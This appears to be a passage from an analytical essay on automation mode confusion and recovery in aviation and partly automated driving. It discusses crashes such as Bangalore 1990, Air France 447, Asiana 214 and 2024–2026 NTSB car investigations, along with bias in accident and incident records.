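If a pilot needs 2 seconds to push the thrust levers forward and the engines then need 8 seconds to produce enough thrust, a pilot who understands the problem 9 seconds before impact is too late. These figures are illustrative, but Indian Airlines flight 605, an Airbus A320, crashed this way at Bangalore in 1990. The FAA's *Airbus A320-231* explains that too little time remained for the engines to reach go-around power and stop the descent. The aircraft came down on a golf course about 2,800 feet short of the runway,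 killing 92 of the 146 people on board, including both pilots.

According to Sarter and Woods, the crew made the discovery ten seconds before impact. A cockpit transcript quoted in the online pilots' forum thread *Did the Asiana crash have basically the same cause* suggests that the discovery was more gradual. A forum post is a weak source, so the exact times may be unreliable.

| Seconds before impact | What the transcript records |
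|---|---|
| About 26 | A remark that the aircraft has been descending in "idle open descent", a mode that keeps the engines at idle |
| 23 to 18 | The pilots discuss switching off the flight directors, which display steering commands, and one notices that his is still on |
| 11 to 8 | One pilot asks whether the autopilot is still engaged, then says it is off |
| About 7 | "Hey, we are going down" |

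If the transcript is accurate, at least one pilot could name the mode about 19 seconds before anyone said that the aircraft was sinking dangerously. The pilots may have thought that switching off the flight directors would solve the problem. They knew about the descent mode, so they had partly re-converged, but they seem not to have realized how urgently they needed thrust. Re-convergence came 26 seconds before impact if it means correctly naming the mode, but 7 seconds before impact if it requires understanding the danger. Only the earlier time would have left the crew useful time to act.

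Autothrottle confusion can also involve too much thrust. On a Boeing 747 approaching Tahiti at night, the autothrottle was on but the autopilot was off. About 500 feet above the touchdown point, the automatic flight system commanded a go-around and moved the thrust levers fully forward. Because the autopilot was off, the nose did not rise as it would in a normal go-around, so the pilots lacked one of the clearest signs that the mode had changed. The FAA's *Boeing 747-428B* reports that they were unaware of the extra thrust for almost 20 seconds.

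A similar confusion can end without a crash if the crew notice the speed in time. Napier-Sewell (2021) describes a flight that was leveling off at 12,000 feet when its captain selected a descent mode before receiving clearance to go lower. The crew also reduced the target speed to 250 knots. The thrust levers moved back to idle, and the autothrottle then entered a mode that left them there. The selected altitude was still 12,000 feet, so the aircraft stayed level without enough thrust to keep its speed. When the crew realized how much speed they had lost, they abruptly lowered the nose. Unlike the crew at Bangalore, they were high enough to regain speed by descending.

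The machine may also respond unexpectedly to a recovery action. Aviation Today's *The Role of Moded Input Devices in Airliner Accidents* reports on a study of controls whose effect depends on the mode, including thrust levers and control columns. In some accidents, such a control started the trouble or kept the crew from intervening in time. A pilot who has noticed a dangerous speed may therefore still need to know the mode, because thrust levers pushed forward do not always stay there.

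Investigators sometimes treat this kind of confusion as one of several causes. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) covers the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, at San Francisco in July 2013. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the contributing factors in the report included complicated autothrottle and autopilot logic that Boeing's documents and the airline's training described inadequately, which made a mode error more likely. They also included fatigue, poor communication and inadequate supervision by the instructor pilot. A better mode display might have helped this crew, but it would not have fixed those other problems.

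### Air France flight 447

The crew of Air France flight 447 had more height than the crew at Bangalore, but they never identified the state of their aircraft. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice probably clogged a Pitot probe, one of the tubes used to measure airspeed. The airspeed readings no longer agreed, and the autopilot disconnected.

*Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer* (2018) uses the official French investigation to explain that the flight controls also changed mode. In an Airbus, a *control law* is the set of rules by which computers turn a pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. *Normal law* prevents the pilot from raising the nose far enough to stall the aircraft. The failure switched the controls to *alternate law 2*, which lacks some of normal law's protections, so a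 pull on the stick that would have been safe a minute earlier could now cause a stall.

One of the pilots made aggressive nose-up inputs, and the aircraft stalled. The loss of speed indications was only temporary, but the crew could not recover from the stall (Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik, 2017, *Cognition, Technology, and Organizational Limits*). The aircraft fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French investigators named the crew's failure to diagnose the stall as one of the causes.

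*Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow* argues that the "only explanation" for the pilot's inputs on flight 447 is a mistaken belief that the aircraft was still in normal law. Such mode confusion may well have played a part, but pilots also pull back in a stall in aircraft without normal law's stall protection. In *Flight Path Management (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2010), Boeing's Dave Carbaugh calls continued pulling the natural reaction of flight crews. His example is the 2009 Colgan Air crash, in which the pilots of a turboprop without Airbus control laws never moved the column forward of neutral after the stick shaker activated. Another speaker explains that a surprised pilot may put too much pressure on the controls. The inputs on flight 447 could therefore reflect mode confusion, a startled reaction, poor understanding of stalls, or some combination.

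The crew did not have to identify the frozen probe or the control law to recover. By 2010, five manufacturers had agreed on a generic stall recovery procedure for all airplane types, except just after liftoff. The pilot disengages the autopilot and autothrottle, lowers the nose until the airplane is out of the stall, levels the wings and adjusts thrust as needed. The procedure works whatever caused the stall, but the pilot must first recognize the stall. Carbaugh acknowledges that pushing the controls forward can feel wrong when the nose is already low and the airplane is losing altitude.

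Van den Eijkel observes that divergence may be less binary than in Silva and Hansman's definition. A crew may recognize an engine failure and handle it correctly without learning whether a worn fuel line or a software fault caused it. He argues that such a crew never truly re-converges in flight. But by that standard, almost no crew would re-converge after an unexpected failure. A more useful test is whether the crew understands enough to choose the right action. The crew of flight 447 could have passed this test without knowing about the ice, if they knew they were in a stall.

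Oliver and colleagues blame part of the crew's difficulty on the protections that had kept earlier flights safe. Automation that prevents dangerous maneuvers also keeps pilots from gaining experience near the limits, so when they suddenly lose that protection, they face a situation they have seldom or never encountered. The case study makes this mechanism plausible but cannot measure its effect, because other crews with similar experience might have recovered. Training at the time had a related gap, in that very few pilots had ever practiced a stall with the autopilot engaged. David McKenney, who had co-chaired a US working group on stalls, said in 2010 that the crews in the events the group examined had almost all been on an instrument approach with the autopilot and autothrottle on.

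### Driving investigations in 2026

Recent US investigations of partly automated cars do not fully establish what the drivers believed. On 31 March 2026, the NTSB presented its findings on two 2024 crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads but requires them to keep watching the road. In San Antonio and Philadelphia, cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 miles per hour, and three people died. *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026) reports that neither the drivers nor the automation braked or steered away.

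According to *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*, the NTSB concluded that the drivers had treated the system as self-driving when it was only an aid. That could be mode confusion or deliberate misuse. The San Antonio driver was probably distracted by the navigation system, and the Philadelphia driver was intoxicated and using a phone. The NTSB's term, "overreliance", covers both a false belief about the system and a careless decision to depend on it.

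The San Antonio driver received two alerts to watch the road about 30 seconds before the crash. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels more than half a mile in that time, so an attentive driver would have had a good chance to respond. But the alerts concerned the driver's attention and did not indicate that the car had failed to detect the vehicle ahead. The NTSB also found that the driver monitoring systems could miss glances away from the road. Ford noted that the investigation found no defect or equipment failure in BlueCruise.

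A crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 comes closer to a disagreement about the mode. The driver of a Tesla told police that he had the self-driving software on. According to AP's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026), the NTSB concluded in a report that he had overridden the feature by pressing hard on the accelerator. Moments later the car sped down a residential street and hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside.

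The driver's statement and the NTSB's conclusion may both be true, because a driver can leave a system switched on while overriding it with the pedal. Degani's cruise control was in such a state before it began controlling the car's speed on the exit ramp. The Tesla driver may have thought the software was controlling the speed, pressed the wrong pedal by mistake, or given the police an inaccurate account. The NTSB did not find that he was confused about the mode. It established what he did to the car's controls, but to show a mismatch an investigator would also need evidence of what he thought the system was doing.

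### Which events leave a record

Accident files and voluntary reports give opposite impressions of how well people recover. Suppose crews recover from 9,990 of 10,000 mismatches, and the other ten end in accidents. Investigators write about the ten accidents, and pilots report 300 of the recoveries. The recovery rate is then zero in the accident files and 100 percent in the voluntary reports, while the true rate is 99.9 percent. Surveys such as the Dutch one have the same bias as voluntary reports, because only survivors can answer them.

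Rosenkrans reports preliminary results from a US working group on cockpit automation, which directly compared records of 9,165 flights watched by observers, 734 ASRS incidents, 20 major incidents and 26 accidents.

| Source | Manual handling error | Equipment malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Observed normal flights | About 25% | Slightly over 30% |
| ASRS reports | Under 10% | Not given |
| Major incidents | 30% | Over 50% |
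| Accidents | Slightly over 60% | About 15% |

Observers recorded manual handling errors at least two and a half times as often as pilots reported them. Pilots may not notice some errors, or may not think them worth reporting. The figure for accidents is higher still, which is consistent with poor handling making a crash more likely, but investigators also search much harder for errors after a crash. Malfunctions were present in a larger share of major incidents than of accidents. An equipment failure alone may make a harmless flight count as a major incident, whereas accidents are recorded whatever their cause. The figures for normal flights also include minor equipment faults known before departure, and there were few major incidents and accidents to compare.

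False beliefs are particularly hard to find in such records. An analysis quoted by MITRE, a US research organization, identified lack of mode awareness in only 6 percent of reports and suggested that this was because people find it difficult to report what they were not aware of. *State Misinterpretation in Flight Crew Behaviour* (Baxter, 2000) also describes misreadings of a system's state as unobservable and fairly infrequent.

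Researchers can learn more about recovery by comparing crews who faced the same problem. One report for the FAA studied accidents in which the flight crew intervened and prevented the worst possible outcome. The report adds successful actions to the accident record but leaves out crews who prevented an accident altogether.

Business & Commercial Aviation (2020) reports that the autothrottle on the aircraft used for Turkish Airlines flight 1951 had entered the same "RETARD" mode on two flights in the previous 48 hours. Both crews noticed the annunciation, the falling speed and the unusually high nose, disconnected the autothrottle and landed safely. This shows that pilots could recover from the fault, but it doesn't show that the crew of flight 1951 were less capable. The fault may have been easier to see on the earlier flights if the engines went to idle when the pilots expected more power.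 To separate the crews' skill from the circumstances, an investigator would need the speeds, thrust settings and workload on all three approaches.
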